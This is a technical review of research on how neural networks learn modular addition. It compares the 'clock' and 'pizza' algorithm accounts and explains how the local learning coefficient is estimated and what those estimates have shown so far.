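Write u for w_k a and v for w_k b, and suppose that each neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs. Then

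cos(u + φ) + cos(v + φ) = (cos u + cos v) cos φ − (sin u + sin v) sin φ.

Although the phase varies between neurons, the two brackets are the same for every neuron at this frequency, so each neuron receives a weighted sum of the same two numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings. Plotting the neurons' inputs for every pair (a, b) gives points that fill a flat disc, the set of sums or averages that the pizza algorithm uses.

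If the two phases differ, the neurons need four numbers: cos u, sin u, cos v and sin v. These keep the positions of a and b separate, and the points lie on a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. Adding cos u to cos v and sin u to sin v flattens the torus into the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correctly point out that the clock's representation cannot occur under the theorem's conditions. But this follows directly from the assumption that the neurons are simple, because sums of separate waves in a and b never produce a wave in a + b. The theorem also sorts networks into two exact cases, and real networks match neither perfectly. Determining whether clocks occur therefore requires measuring real networks.

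The most persuasive measurement used Models A and B, which Zhong and colleagues had released. In each network, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the neurons that share one frequency and looked for the directions along which their inputs vary most. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in both networks, and the points formed the same disc. If Model B, Zhong and colleagues' standard example of a clock, added angles exactly in its attention layer, all pairs with the same sum would have landed on the same point of a circle. Instead, it has the pizza's representation at the stage where the two algorithms should differ most.

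To test how general this is, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention; one added the two embeddings and the other concatenated them (placed them side by side). For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that produced the strongest response. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b. These pairs clustered along the line a = b in both kinds of transformer but spread much more widely in the concatenating networks.

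They compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that is zero for identical distributions and grows as samples from the two become easier to tell apart. The MMD was 0.034 between the two kinds of transformer, and about 0.17 to 0.20 between each of them and the concatenating networks. The difference between the two kinds of transformer was small but still statistically significant.

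A second method counted holes in the shape formed by the points. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. With 100 seeds at each depth, the first layer usually formed a disc in both kinds of transformer and a torus in the concatenating networks. Counting holes ignores everything else about a shape, so it would not detect smaller differences between two discs.

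In the networks of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, each neuron has a single input phase and an output phase twice as large, which corresponds to the disc. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studied networks with separate weights for the two inputs and found that the two phases were independent and spread evenly, which corresponds to the torus. These two independent studies suggest that the difference between disc and torus depends largely on whether a network has to treat its two inputs alike.

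### Where the two kinds of transformer still differ

The appendix to the study by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contains contrary evidence. They computed Zhong and colleagues' two scores for their own networks, using all 205,379 triples for gradient symmetricity instead of a sample of 100. The table compares the gap between the two kinds of transformer with the largest gap between any two of the four designs.

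| Measure | MMD between constant and learned attention | Largest MMD between any two designs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase alignment, by strongest response | 0.034 | 0.289 |
| Phase alignment, by centre of response | 0.021 | 0.261 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.249 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.350 |

The gap between the transformers is about a tenth of the largest gap for phase alignment, and more than half of it for gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two are "very close to each other under all metrics", although they describe the 0.775 as a very strong difference in their own table. They are right that the two groups overlap, so neither score is enough to identify every network's attention type, but overlapping groups can still differ substantially.

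MMD measures how easily two groups can be separated, so tightly clustered groups can have an MMD of 0.775 even when their average scores are close. For example, networks that add their embeddings directly must have a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1, so any group that falls slightly short of 1 will have a large MMD from them. This may be why the MMD between these networks and constant-attention transformers is 1.27, which is larger than the MMD between the two kinds of transformer.

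Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain the scores by the gap between each neuron's two phases. When this gap varies from neuron to neuron, the pizza factor averages out and the correct logit depends less on a − b. They report that transformers with learned attention cover a wide range between the adding networks and the concatenating ones, while constant attention makes unequal phases harder to learn. On this account, both scores place networks along a continuous scale.

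Differences in phase are only part of the explanation. In the transformers with learned attention, some first-layer neurons also received a wave in a + b, which a simple neuron cannot have. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a "weak non-linearity", too weak to supply this wave to every neuron. This weak nonlinearity is still a small amount of the multiplication that defines the clock. Nanda and colleagues' network was similarly mixed, with attention supplying products at only two of its five frequencies.

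Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in a short abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, that both architectures contain both mechanisms, with pizza neurons in the first layer and clock interactions in later layers and in the logits. The point about the logits adds little, because any network of this type that answers correctly must have logits that depend on a + b − c, however it computed them.

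### Whether the same representation means the same algorithm

Model B's gradient symmetricity is only 33%, even though more than 99% of the variance in its neuron inputs lies on the pizza's disc. This is possible because the variance figure covers only what the neurons receive for the 3,481 pairs that the network processes, while gradient symmetricity depends on how the logits would change if an embedding moved slightly away from its learned position. With learned attention, such a move also changes the attention weights, which affects the logits in a way that has no counterpart in a constant-attention network. Two networks can therefore have almost the same representation for every real input and still respond differently to small changes to the embeddings.

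Fuentes and colleagues also argue, more generally, that the shape of a representation does not determine how the next stage of the network stretches or distorts it. They suggest comparing this distortion in the two kinds of transformer that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied, but this comparison has not yet been done.

This distinction matters for measures of loss geometry because the embeddings are parameters, and such measures depend in part on how the logits change when the embeddings change. Among the scores in the table, gradient symmetricity is the closest to what a geometric measure would detect, and it also differs most between the two kinds of transformer.

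The evidence from representations is stronger against the clock than for a single algorithm. If Model B used the clock algorithm, its first layer would map pairs with the same sum to the same point, and it does not. To show that two networks share an algorithm, one would also have to show that they process the disc in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue for this by noting that in Model B, as in Model A, the neurons respond most strongly when a and b are close, and they infer that the logits must also depend on a − b. But most of the pattern in the neurons does not carry through to the output, since Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 means that a − b accounts for at most 28% of the variance in its correct logits.

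Two features of the experiment also limit what it can show about clocks and pizzas:

- **Grouping.** Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped networks by type of attention and not by their scores. They list 1,024 hidden neurons per layer, twice as many as in the standard networks of Zhong and colleagues, who found that widening a transformer favours pizzas. The learned-attention group may therefore include many pizzas, which would make the two groups look more alike than clocks and pizzas really are.
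- **Training.** The transformers with learned attention had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with constant attention. Some of the differences between the groups, or some of the similarities, could be due to these settings.

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for what counts as an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues say in an appendix that they identify the pizza algorithm by its pattern of logits, not by the circuit that produces it. Their reason is that any sum of single waves that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w_k(a − b)/2), however the network computes that sum. This is essentially the algebra behind the disc, so the two groups agree on the mathematics.

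Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use a much broader standard. They propose, as a hypothesis, that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle:

(cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v) → (cos(u + v), sin(u + v)).

They treat the disc as one possible intermediate step in this map. But any network that starts with circular embeddings and ends with the angle of the sum computes this map, at least approximately. By this standard, even the concatenating networks share the algorithm, although they have a torus where the others have a disc. The hypothesis is therefore close to the claim that the networks solve the same problem. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, makes a narrower claim in its abstract, that clocks and pizzas are "equivalent representations". The evidence supports this better than it supports a shared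 algorithm, if "equivalent" means nearly the same in the first layer.

The dispute attracted attention because of the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can apply much of what they learn about one network to others. The clock and the pizza seemed to be a counterexample in one of the simplest tasks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that their results restore the hypothesis in a modified form, in which networks learn either a common shape or a flattened version of it.

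Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and other researchers have not settled on a view. Nguyen's (2026) study of modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock*, presents the clock and the pizza as evidence that several algorithms can solve one task, and also says that the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem unifies the known algorithms for addition. Fuentes and colleagues report the finding that the representations are equivalent without taking a side.

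### What a null result would mean

If there are two algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues claim, and the labels are accurate, a geometric measure that gives similar values for clocks and pizzas has failed. If there is only one algorithm, similar values are correct, and a clear separation would be suspect because it would have to come from some other difference, such as the type of attention or the training settings.

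The evidence fits a third possibility better than either of these. Transformers trained on modular addition seem to share the pizza's basic representation in their first layer, but differ in degree in how much multiplication their attention performs and how far their neurons' phases diverge. The labels would then mark the two ends of a range. Comparing group averages would be a poor test of the geometric measure, especially if the groups overlap as much as the two kinds of transformer do. A better test would be to train many networks of a single design and check whether the measure rises or falls with gradient symmetricity. Finding no such trend across a wide range of symmetricity scores would count against the measure.

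The labels are more reliable for the contrast between the disc and the torus. Networks that add their embeddings are far from networks that concatenate them on every score in the table, and Zhong and colleagues had already found that the two designs behave very differently. A geometric measure that could not separate them would miss a difference that both groups of researchers have observed. However, concatenating networks have extra input weights, so a successful separation might reflect the architecture rather than the mechanism.

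## The local learning coefficient and why it might register an algorithm

A geometric test needs a number to compare between networks, whether clocks and pizzas are two algorithms or two ends of a range. The usual choice is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted a quantity Watanabe had defined for a whole model to describe the loss landscape around a single trained network.

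### Measuring the volume of low loss

Suppose a trained network has parameters w*, and w* is a local minimum of the loss L. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby region where the loss is at most L(w*) + ε. Watanabe's theory implies that this volume shrinks, as ε goes to zero, according to the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1, the last factor disappears. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby parameter settings have almost the same loss as the trained network.

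With a single parameter, the loss w² is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. The loss w⁴ is flatter near its minimum. Its interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the first interval becomes 100 times shorter and the second only 10 times shorter.

Adding a parameter that doesn't affect the loss leaves λ unchanged, because the interval just becomes a strip. In the table's examples, each parameter can vary between −1 and 1.

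| Loss | Parameters | Volume with loss at most ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | 2 | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | πε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2)(−log ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

In a regular model, the type that classical statistics assumes, the loss curves upward from a minimum in every direction. With d parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. How steeply the loss curves affects only the constant c. Every minimum of a regular model therefore has the same λ, which could not be used to tell mechanisms apart. In a neural network, d/2 is only an upper limit, and λ can differ from one minimum to another. The quantity 2λ can be thought of as an effective number of parameters, although it need not be a whole number. Lau and colleagues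 also interpret λ in terms of information. When m = 1, halving an already small loss tolerance ε means that specifying the parameters takes about λ more bits.

Mathematicians calculate λ exactly by changing variables until the loss becomes a product of powers. For the product w₁²w₂⁴, the powers 2 and 4 give the candidates 1/2 and 1/4, and λ is the smaller one, 1/4. Finding suitable variables is intractable for most networks, but an exact formula exists for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices with no nonlinear step in between. Researchers use these networks to check their estimates of λ.

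### Which solution a Bayesian learner prefers

Singular learning theory gives λ a role in learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It starts with a prior distribution φ(w) over all of them and gives more weight to those that fit the data. After n training examples with average loss L_n, the posterior probability of a region U around w* is proportional to exp(−F_n), where

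F_n = −log ∫_U exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n.

F_n is the local free energy, and the region where it is lowest has the most probability. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ has more probability once n is large enough. The ratio of their probabilities grows roughly as n raised to the difference between their λs.

In a model with output w₁w₂²x, the settings (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give zero for every input. If the correct output is always zero, the loss near the first setting is proportional to w₁², so λ = 1/2. Near the second it is proportional to w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4. At n = 10,000, the posterior therefore puts about n^(1/4) = 10 times as much mass near the second setting as near the first, apart from constants. The two settings make the same predictions, but λ is lower at the second because an error in w₂ there affects the output only through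 its square.

When the losses differ, the solution with more posterior weight depends on the amount of data. Suppose that solution A has a loss 0.001 lower than solution B, but a λ that is 5 higher. At n = 10,000, the lower loss adds 10 to A's log posterior weight relative to B, and the higher λ subtracts 46, so B has more weight. At n = 100,000, the two terms are 100 and 58, so A has more weight.

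*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to memorising and generalising solutions of modular addition. The paper stresses that n is the number of examples, not training steps. Free energy can indicate which solution a Bayesian learner would favour, but not when gradient descent will move from one to the other. If clocks and pizzas had the same loss but different values of λ, a Bayesian learner with enough data would favour the type with the smaller λ, but ordinary training might not.

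### Estimating λ from a trained network

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by perturbing a trained network and measuring how far its loss rises. The method relies on a consequence of the volume law. Suppose one draws parameters near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ(L(w) − L(w*))), where β controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. If m = 1, the volume between loss levels ε and ε + dε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) dε. The average rise in loss is then

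∫ ε^λ exp(−nβε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε) dε = λ/(nβ).

Multiplying by nβ gives the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)).

The recommended value in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n. For the full table of 3,481 sums with p = 59, this makes nβ about 427, so a λ of 100 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.23.

The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at w* and repeatedly changes the parameters by

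Δw = (η/2) · [−nβ∇L(w) − γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance η.

The gradient term moves the parameters downhill, the term with γ pulls them back towards the starting point, and the noise spreads them out. To save time, Lau and colleagues compute each gradient on a small random batch of the data and record the loss on the same batch. They discard the early steps, average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ. Every setting can distort the result:

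| Setting | What it controls | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size η | Distance moved per step | The draws do not spread out, so λ̂ is too low or close to zero | Numerical errors make λ̂ too high, or the run breaks down |
| Number of steps | Time to spread out | The loss is still rising, so λ̂ is too low | Wasted computation |
| Burn-in | Early steps discarded | Losses from near the start make λ̂ too low | Fewer draws to average |
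| Pull γ | Distance from w* | The draws may reach a region of lower loss, making λ̂ negative | The pull outweighs the loss, so λ̂ reflects little of the geometry |
| Inverse temperature nβ | Scale of loss differences explored | The draws leave the region where the volume law holds | Stable sampling needs very small steps |
| Batch size | Examples per gradient | Gradient noise disturbs the sampling | More computation |

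Lau and colleagues found that the step size is the most important setting. They recommend tuning it with a check from a related sampling method, which calculates the probability of accepting each step as numerically sound, until that probability averages between 0.9 and 0.95. They also advise checking that the recorded loss has flattened, since even a slow upward drift can mean that the coefficient is seriously underestimated.

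The effect of γ is easy to calculate for a direction in which the loss is ½hx², where h is the curvature. The direction contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. With nβ = 427 and γ = 1, a curvature of 0.1 contributes 0.49, almost the full half, and a curvature of 0.0001 contributes only 0.02. Raising γ to 100 reduces the first figure to 0.15. The estimator is thus a soft count of curved directions, and γ helps to set the threshold. Cullen and colleagues also found that their estimates depended on γ, and concluded that comparisons require the same settings throughout.

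Finite data adds another error. For the loss w₁²w₂² in the table of examples, perfect sampling at nβ = 427 would give about 0.38 instead of 0.5, because the effect of the logarithmic factor shrinks very slowly as nβ grows. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) notes a similar shift for this loss even at nβ = 10,000.

A more serious difficulty for modular addition is that the trained network may not be at a minimum of the cross-entropy loss. Training with weight decay stops roughly where the weight-decay gradient balances the cross-entropy gradient, so the cross-entropy still has a slope there. For a loss that is exactly linear with gradient g, Cai calculated that the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ in the notation used here. With nβ = 427, γ = 1 and ‖g‖ = 0.01, this is about −18. The true loss also has curvature, which raises the estimate, so the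 two effects may partly cancel and leave a plausible but misleading number.

Cai studies an alternative estimate, (nβ)² · Var(L), which uses the variance of the loss and doesn't need the loss at w*. The same slope would raise this estimate by 18, and batch noise also inflates it. In one test on networks that classify handwritten digits, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at one stage of training. Cai's method estimates this noise by measuring the loss several times at the same parameters, then subtracts it.

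The theory behind the estimator is also incomplete. Watanabe proved that it is asymptotically unbiased when the draws stay inside a closed neighbourhood of w*. The pull towards w* makes the draws less likely to leave but does not confine them, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that using this pull gives the same λ under suitable conditions. *From Global to Local* adds that existing proofs of SGLD's convergence use assumptions that degenerate losses probably violate.

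The main evidence for the method is therefore empirical. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* compared five samplers on such networks and found that the best was a version of SGLD that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients. Plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning. No exact λ is available for a trained transformer, so estimates there are useful mainly for comparing similar networks measured with the same settings.

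### From algorithm to geometry

The argument that λ might register an algorithm has four premises:

1. A network's parameters specify a computation, and a small change to the parameters is a small change to the steps of that computation.
2. Two algorithms can give the same outputs and still respond differently to small changes in their steps.
3. Those responses determine how the loss rises around the parameters, which its Taylor expansion describes.
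4. The Taylor expansion determines λ.

If all four premises are true, two networks with identical outputs can have different values of λ because they use different algorithms. The link from responses to the loss holds because, for fixed data, the loss depends only on the outputs. The link from the Taylor expansion to λ is established mathematics. Only the premises about parameters and algorithms are doubtful.

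Lau and colleagues give an example in which parameters do not work like the steps of a computation. A model has a single parameter w between 0 and 1 and the output

w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, and λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it computes f₂, and λ = 1/16, because small changes to w barely affect w⁸. The lookup table has the lower λ only because of the way the model uses its parameter. λ therefore measures how precisely this particular model must set its parameters, not how simple the function is. Lau and colleagues think that the weights of a real network are more like source code than like this tuning knob, but they offer this as an intuition.

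Murfet and Troiani support the claim about algorithms with their noisy Turing machines, whose parameters really are source code. A universal machine runs each program and may misread its code. For each kind of misreading i and each input x, they count the ways in which a single misreading makes the output wrong, and call this count gᵢ(x). The function they expand is the average squared probability of a wrong output, which has the same λ as the loss. Its second derivative for misreadings i and j is

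2 · average over x of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x).

Combinations of misreadings determine the higher derivatives in a similar way. The second derivative for a pair of misreadings is zero if they never spoil the same input. So if a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with separate instructions, the matrix of second derivatives contains a block of zeros.

Murfet and Troiani analyse a small program that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. They run it for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. Its code allows 30 kinds of misreading, and 24 of these cannot make any output wrong on their own. Three of the other six affect only the output for BA, where the program has to move past the B and then recognise the A. Two of these three make it move wrongly, and the third makes it fail to accept. Because all three affect the same input, together they produce only one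 direction in which the loss curves. The remaining three misreadings add one each, so the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions.

Error correction lowers the upper bound on λ. If a program can correct any C misreadings among d permitted kinds, and no other kinds can occur, then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). For the 24 harmless kinds, C = 1, so λ is at most 6, compared with 12 for a regular model. The bound is restricted to permitted kinds because no program can correct a misreading that corrupts the final output.

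This work shows in detail how a program's structure shapes the loss around it, but it provides less direct evidence that two particular programs for the same task have different λs. Murfet and Troiani describe a second program that accepts the same strings, but they compared them in only one direction, where the geometry was identical. They also point out that the geometry depends on the universal machine. A machine that recognised part of a program and looked up the result would hide the structure of that part. In a neural network, the architecture plays the role of the universal machine, which is a reason to compare clocks and pizzas in networks with the same architecture.

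The argument applies to clocks and pizzas to some extent, because transformers with learned and constant attention respond differently to small changes in their embeddings. But it isn't enough to predict which type has the larger λ, or whether the difference would exceed the estimation error.

### Why λ alone cannot identify a mechanism

Even an exact value of λ would not identify the mechanism. The losses w₁² and w₁²w₂² both have λ = 1/2, although the first forms a straight valley and the second forms two valleys that cross. Their multiplicities m differ, but the estimator does not measure m. Differences between mechanisms can also offset each other in the total. When separate groups of parameters contribute separate terms to the loss, their λs add up. A clock network might have tightly constrained attention weights and loosely constrained neurons, a pizza network might have the reverse,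 and the totals could be equal.

A difference in λ̂ is ambiguous too. The curvature of the cross-entropy depends on how uncertain the predictions are, a weighting that Lžičař makes explicit. When a network gives the correct answer a probability very close to one, small changes to its logits hardly affect the loss, so a more confident network can have a lower λ̂ than a less confident one with the same mechanism. Confidence could contribute to a difference in λ̂ between clocks and pizzas, because pizzas tend to be less confident on nearly opposite pairs.

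Unlike many measures of flatness, λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss also preserves λ. Such a change stretches volumes only by bounded factors, which affect the constant c but not the exponent. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights in a way that preserves the loss therefore does not change λ.

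The estimate is less robust because the noise and the pull are equally strong for every parameter, whatever its units. With nβ = 427 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.15 to the estimate. Rescaling the parameter so that a change one-tenth as large has the same effect raises the curvature to 0.1 and the contribution to 0.49.

Invariance also does not make λ independent of network size, because a smooth, invertible change of variables cannot relate networks with different numbers of parameters. Lžičař proves that, under certain conditions, inert or duplicated parameters leave the learning coefficient unchanged, but a spare neuron is not always inert. Suppose a neuron adds abx to the output and its weights, a and b, are both zero. The neuron has no effect on the predictions, but making both weights nonzero would raise the loss by an amount proportional to a²b². If no other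 neuron can cancel this contribution, the spare neuron adds 1/2 to λ.

Cullen and colleagues derived a formula that shows how strongly width can matter. They studied two-layer networks that square the input to each neuron and train on a squared-error loss. For a typical solution with K active neurons,

λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

until K is large enough for λ to reach a ceiling. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, and one combination of them merely rescales the neuron. With p = 59, every neuron adds 88 to λ, so doubling the width doubles λ even if the network adds numbers in the same way.

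Solutions with circles are far from typical, because many neurons share a frequency and have related phases. Cullen and colleagues note that such relations can lower λ, and that in some cases only distinct, active neurons contribute to it. The formula therefore may not hold for a trained clock or pizza network. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reports slightly higher estimates for larger networks, but the estimates grew less than network size did.

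## What learning-coefficient estimates have separated on modular addition

Researchers have estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of modular addition networks since October 2023. The estimates separate networks that memorise the addition table from networks that generalise. No one appears to have published estimates for networks labelled as clocks and pizzas, so whether the LLC can tell those two algorithms apart is still an open question.

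### The hackathon estimates

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob made the first estimates at a hackathon in Melbourne and described them in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. Their networks had no attention. Two separate weight matrices mapped the embeddings of a and b to the hidden layer, where each neuron added the two contributions and applied GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. This is equivalent to concatenating the embeddings, so these networks have the design whose neurons usually form a torus.

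The local learning coefficient (LLC) was estimated for five primes p, up to 53, and averaged over five separately trained networks for each. The averages rose almost linearly with p, with a slope of about 8, which puts the estimate for p = 53 near 424.

Their theory gave 4p as the smallest number of dimensions a solution can use. They left the derivation to a later post, but the figure probably comes from a single circle, which needs two coordinates for each of the p inputs and two output weights for each of the p answers. The measured slope was twice as large, and they suggested this was because any two circles were enough to keep the loss within the sampler's tolerance. The estimate would then reflect the dimensions needed for two circles, however many the network had learned.

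The comparison with theory may be off by another factor of two. Panickssery and Vaintrob define the learning coefficient as d in the volume law ε^(d/2), which makes it 2λ, but Lau and colleagues' estimator returns λ. If the predicted 4p counts dimensions, it corresponds to λ = 2p, and the measured slope of 8 is four times the predicted slope. The linear relationship with p holds under either definition and is the more secure result.

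The estimates also changed little with the number of circles. At p = 53, networks learned between four and seven circles, but their estimates stayed within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob's explanation is that each sufficient set of circles has its own valley of low loss, and a network with several circles sits where these valleys cross. A crossing need not change the learning coefficient, just as w₁² and w₁²w₂² both have λ = 1/2. They caution that networks with several circles have a much lower loss than this explanation implies. They also expect the estimate to be independent of the number of circles only when weight decay is moderate, and to grow with the number of circles when weight decay is strong.

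The LLC estimate hardly changes with the number of frequencies a network learns. This makes it easier to compare clocks and pizzas, because networks of either type vary in that number. But it also means that networks can differ internally, as one with seven frequencies does from one with four, and still have nearly the same LLC estimate.

### Memorising networks

Learning-coefficient estimates for Panickssery and Vaintrob's control networks, which could only memorise random symmetric tables, grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, the estimates were close to 0.8p², the number of training pairs, apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, 0.8p² is 500, compared with about 200 on the line for generalising networks.

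The measurements on random tables and on real addition barely overlap in p. A memorising network needs more parameters as the table grows, and Panickssery and Vaintrob trusted their results for random tables only up to p = 25, while their primes for real addition began at 23. They continued the random tables up to p = 40, where the memorising networks still had the higher estimates but the quadratic curve fitted less well. They attributed the poorer fit to networks that were too small.

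The close match with 0.8p² may be partly a coincidence. In a symmetric table, (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer, so a network that exploited the symmetry would have to store only about 308 answers for a training set of 500 pairs at p = 25.

The size of the estimates raises a more serious doubt. At the standard setting, nβ is about 80 for 500 training pairs, so an estimate of 500 means the loss rose by about 6.2 on average during sampling. A network that guessed, giving all 25 answers equal probability, would have a loss of 3.2. If Panickssery and Vaintrob used this setting, their sampler moved the memorising networks to parameters where the loss was worse than guessing, well outside the region where the volume law holds. Even if the reported figures are twice λ, the average rise is 3.1, which is about the loss from guessing.

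In that case, the quadratic growth is weak support for the theory, because a sampler that reduced every network to guessing would return roughly nβ log p, which also grows approximately as p². Sampling damaged the generalising networks less. At p = 53, an estimate of 424 corresponds to a rise in loss of about 1.5, against a loss of 4.0 for guessing, which fits the suggestion that some circles remained intact. The estimates do show that random changes to the weights damage memorised answers more than the circles, but they may provide little information about the exponent at small tolerances.

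### A formula for networks that square

Cullen and colleagues derived their formula for networks with a squaring activation by counting the ways small changes to the weights can alter the predictions. Such a network scores each answer c as xᵀQ_c x, where Q_c is a matrix specific to that answer. The input x has d = 2p entries, all zero except one marking a and one marking b. The weights affect the predictions only through the matrices Q_c.

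A neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v adds v_c·wwᵀ to the matrix for answer c. Changing v can alter the matrices in p independent ways. Changing w at right angles to itself adds d − 1 more. Lengthening w adds nothing new, because it only rescales the neuron's contribution, and v can do the same. Each neuron therefore supplies d + p − 1 directions, and for K neurons in general position

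λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

At p = 59 this is the 88 per neuron given earlier. A classical count of the neuron's 177 weights would give 88.5, so the formula describes an almost regular network, with only one degenerate direction per neuron. If clocks and pizzas differ in λ, the difference must come from features the formula omits, such as shared frequencies and related phases.

The formula also cannot hold for the widest networks in the study. Cullen and colleagues' main experiment used p = 53, 1,024 neurons and 40% of the table, for which the formula gives λ = 80,896. The training set has about 1,120 pairs with 53 outputs each, or roughly 59,500 numbers to fit. Near an exact fit, the squared error can curve in at most that many directions, so the same kind of count gives a λ of at most about 30,000. Cullen and colleagues present the formula as a reference value and accept that trained networks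 may fall below it. They also treat their estimates as meaningful only up to a scale set by the sampler.

The paper's formulas for memorising networks do not allow a fair comparison with generalising networks. They assume that the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output weights learn, which removes two thirds of the parameters. Under this assumption, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. At p = 59, the upper limit is 29.5 per neuron, a third of the 88 for a generalising network. A direct comparison would therefore make memorising the simpler solution, although the paper argues the opposite. The evidence that generalising networks have a lower LLC comes from estimates, not the formulas.

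In the experiments, the final estimates grew linearly with both p and the number of neurons, as the formula predicts. Networks of every width generalised, so the estimates changed several-fold without a matching change in accuracy. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network is more than a small solution with spare neurons. But the cap set by the training data should take effect at about 380 neurons for p = 53, so any linear growth beyond that width needs another explanation.

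By contrast, Panickssery and Vaintrob reported a slight effect of size across networks whose parameter counts differed more than threefold. The two studies differ in their activation functions, losses and sampler settings, and no one has yet worked out which of these explains the disagreement. Until someone does, a difference in LLC between networks of different widths is hard to attribute to the algorithm.

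### Estimates during training

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the LLC through training, using 100 random seeds at p = 53. As the networks grokked, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed, although training accuracy hardly changed. The LLC kept falling after the networks had generalised, then levelled off. The sampler used only the training pairs, so validation data did not directly affect the estimates. The same pattern appeared with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays.

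Panickssery and Vaintrob had seen something similar at 25 checkpoints in a network trained modulo 53. The loss gradient is not yet zero in a partly trained network, which biases the estimates. To limit this bias, they let the sampler move only at right angles to the initial gradient. They describe this as an ad hoc extension of the method, and the resulting estimates as more sensitive to the method's settings than those for a fully trained network.

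These curves are good evidence that the LLC changes when a network stops memorising, but weaker evidence that it responds to the particular algorithm that replaces memorisation, because the size of the weights and the shape of the outputs change over the same period. Training settings also affect the curves. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, networks with higher learning rates reached lower LLC peaks and spent less time with a large gap between training and validation accuracy.

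In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained a network without attention on addition modulo 53 and tracked the LLC alongside an estimate of how many features the hidden layer used. To make this estimate, they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the hidden activity as a combination of a few learned directions. They then calculated how many equally active directions would have the same entropy.

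The feature count dropped sharply at about pass 60, when the network generalised. The LLC rose early and then declined smoothly, with no sharp drop at that point. The correlation between the two was 0.91, but two quantities that fall over the same period will usually correlate, whatever causes each to fall. The feature count was better than the LLC for locating when the mechanism changed.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) ran a larger experiment to test whether the LLC could help explain how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks of the hackathon design on addition modulo 53, and 168 grokked. For each of these 168, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the jump and combined it with the loss to obtain the free energy. The hypothesis, borrowed from the theory of chemical reaction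 rates, was that the waiting time before grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy.

The slope was consistent, but the fit was poor, so the change in free energy explained little of the variation in waiting times. The direction of the slope is also hard to interpret. The paper's formula predicts a positive slope, but Lakkapragada counts a negative one as agreement, apparently because the paper defines the change in free energy with the wrong sign.

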